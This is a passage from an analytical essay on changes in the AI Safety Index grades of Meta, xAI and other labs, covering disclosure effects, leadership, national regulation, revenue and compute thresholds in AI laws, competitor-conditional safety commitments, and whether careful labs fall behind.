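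Some of the change in scores reflects disclosure more than practice. Meta ignored the institute's survey in the winter but answered it in the summer, while xAI answered only in the winter. Answering is one of the indicators for information sharing, and the answers can also provide evidence for other areas. Judging by the letter grades, information sharing accounts for about 0.17 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost and about 0.10 of the 0.22 that Meta gained.

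The grading also changed slightly. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Both indicators belong to the current harms category, where Meta's grade fell. They can't explain xAI's decline, because xAI already had an F in that category.

A change in size doesn't explain either company's change in score. Meta was already very large in the winter. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI merged with SpaceX about five months before taking its new name in July, so it gained a much larger parent before its score fell. SpaceX attributed $7.72 billion of its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 to AI, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Capital spending on that scale buys chips and data centers, but hiring safety researchers would have been a separate decision for xAI.

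Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer has since sued the company, claiming it fired them after they raised safety concerns. The report appeared after June 3, so it can't have affected the grade. If the claim is true, hiring more engineers wouldn't have solved the problem.

### What leaders want

Meta and xAI moved in opposite directions even though both are American, have very large companies behind them, and are subject to California's AI law. Their leaders' priorities are a plausible reason, especially given the change at Meta after its reshuffle, but two companies are too few to establish it.

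A company's priorities are hard to measure because its leaders' statements are a poor guide to them. Reviewers found gaps between reassuring public messages and company conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk, for example, personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while xAI stayed silent on most policy questions.

A company's legal structure is easier to observe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. This structure may help explain why Anthropic already led the index when it was smaller. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and considers the trust good for governance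 but not a body for AI safety.

Two events this summer could provide a better test. OpenAI merged its safety work into its research division as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, Google DeepMind's chief executive stepped aside (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Both happened after the summer edition's evidence cutoff. If Google DeepMind's grades change noticeably in the next edition while its staff stays about the same size, that would be evidence that leaders influence the grades.

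### Customers and country

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed more than most in Stanford's transparency index, possibly because their customers ask more questions. Anthropic did not submit its own report for that index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), yet it earned the best grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index. The two indexes cover different topics, so whether one company counts as more open than another depends on which index is used.

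Mistral also serves businesses, and it came last. The company told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models, which customers can adapt and fit with the safety controls they choose. The objection is partly fair, since one indicator scores developers on whether they stop people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. But a developer can publish a safety framework or test a model before release without controlling its customers' copies. Reflection AI, a startup, published dangerous-capability tests for its first open-weight model, for example.

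Country seems to explain more of the differences than size does. The five American companies averaged 1.78, the three Chinese ones averaged 0.74, and Mistral, the only European company, scored 0.33. But scores varied widely among the American companies, and xAI scored below two of the Chinese ones.

Comparing companies within China removes the effect of country, and size makes almost no difference among them. Alibaba is much bigger than Z.ai, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Country also doesn't explain why DeepSeek, which scored slightly higher than Alibaba in the winter, fell far below it by the summer.

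The grades may also understate what Chinese companies do. Chinese regulators set many of the expectations that American companies express as voluntary promises, and even recommended standards affect how officials judge compliance. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules to make the comparison fairer. The binding rules, however, cover matters such as labeling AI content and assessing a service's security before release, not the most severe risks.

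### Size thresholds in the law

American state laws on advanced AI treat large and small developers differently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and publish risk summaries.

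A smaller developer above the computing threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer below the threshold has neither duty.

Few startups are likely to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Reflection AI's Beam uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, so its initial training would have needed more than 700 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Later rounds of training count too, but developers usually train on tens of trillions of tokens at most. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model falls even further short.

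New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois SB 315 includes independent audits, which the Future of Life Institute considers a real way to hold companies accountable. An audit would probably burden a small developer more than publishing a document would, so the size threshold matters more for audits.

The European Union bases its rules more on computing power than on company size. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers of such models can comply. Small companies that train models this large aren't exempt, but the code offers small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply. The EU normally defines these as companies with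 fewer than 250 employees and limited revenue or assets.

These laws should therefore put little direct pressure on startups to adopt safety findings. They could help indirectly, because a startup can copy parts of the frameworks that large developers must publish, and its customers may begin to expect something similar.

Researchers could use California's revenue threshold to test whether legal duties, rather than size, explain the differences. A developer with revenue just above $500 million probably resembles one just below it in most ways except its legal duties. If the developer above the threshold adopted many more findings, the law would be the likely reason. Too few developers are near the threshold for a convincing comparison now, but researchers could follow individual companies as they cross it.

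Law doesn't explain the differences among the five American companies, whose scores run from 0.65 to 2.66, because all five are large enough that SB 53's full duties apply to them. It may help explain why all five have a safety framework. The institute connects recent updates to these frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. But SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its framework contains, so two companies can comply while protecting the public very differently.

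### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer may adopt a safeguard and later weaken it because a competitor has nothing similar. Stein-Perlman quotes clauses that allowed for this in the frontier safety policies of three leading labs as of August 2025:

- Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
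- Google DeepMind wrote that following its own framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that a competitor had released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It had to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor.

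xAI's policy had no such clause, but that says little about its firmness, since reviewers later found its thresholds effectively non-binding anyway.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three, but its last condition sets a low minimum if the competitor is careless. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's blocks 20%. If OpenAI weakened its filter to block only 30%, it would still be more protective than the competitor's, although OpenAI's other conditions might rule that out.

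None of the quoted clauses requires the competitor to be large. A developer with 300 employees could release a dangerous model without safeguards and give three of the world's biggest labs a reason to weaken theirs. Slow adoption at a small developer could therefore also affect large developers' users.

Pledges to pause development have also weakened. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has retreated too. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−,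 so the panel as a whole seems to have given more weight to the framework's detail than to the lost pledge.

The four companies that weakened their pledges also have the four highest scores in the index. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to weaken, so counting weakened pledges would make the more careful companies look worse than those that made none.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's then chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. In Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only along with the rest of the industry.

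The case for such conditions is that if one lab paused while less careful competitors carried on, the pause would accomplish little and the world would lose a careful lab at the front. The drawback is that every lab can wait for another to go first. Reviewers warned that conditional promises encourage labs to race each other toward lower standards.

### Do careful labs fall behind?

Some people who favor regulation argue that, without a law, more safety research could inadvertently put a careless lab in the lead. Safety work takes time and computing power, so it slows down the labs that do it. When careful labs adopt new safety findings and careless ones ignore them, the careless labs release better models sooner, attract more investment, and can use those models to speed up their own research.

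How serious this is depends heavily on how much safety work slows a lab down. Suppose two labs start level and would each double their models' abilities every four months. If safety work slows one lab by 5%, it completes 5.7 doublings in two years instead of 6, and the other lab ends up 23% ahead. If safety work slows it by 25%, it completes 4.5 doublings, and the other lab's models end up almost three times as capable as its own.

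Research can reduce that burden. Anthropic cut the extra computing its classifiers add to a model from 23.7% to about 1%, and a safeguard that adds so little is easier for even a careless lab to accept. xAI, despite its failing grade, has published results from several free safety tests. The argument is therefore stronger for findings that delay a release or make a company turn away business than for findings that take little to adopt.

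So far, the four labs that scored highest on safety haven't obviously fallen behind. The institute's reviewers named the same four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as the companies racing hardest toward the frontier. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

This record doesn't refute the argument, because the four labs may have kept up partly by dropping their most expensive promises. Commercial success may also pay for safety work, in which case the labs are careful because they are ahead. And caution has sometimes been costly, as when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its model without restrictions.

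Safety research and regulation also depend on each other. A law can require a company to test for dangerous abilities only if someone has worked out how to test for them, and regulators will find it easier to require a safeguard that a few labs already use. Cutting research to pay for lobbying could leave lawmakers with fewer good measures to require.

Regulation helps careful labs keep up only if it also binds their careless competitors, and government action doesn't always do that. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, even though Anthropic had added safeguards to the model. The $500 million threshold in California and New York probably covers any American company able to compete with the leaders for long. A foreign developer that lets anyone download its model would be harder to control, because regulators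 can't recall the copies.
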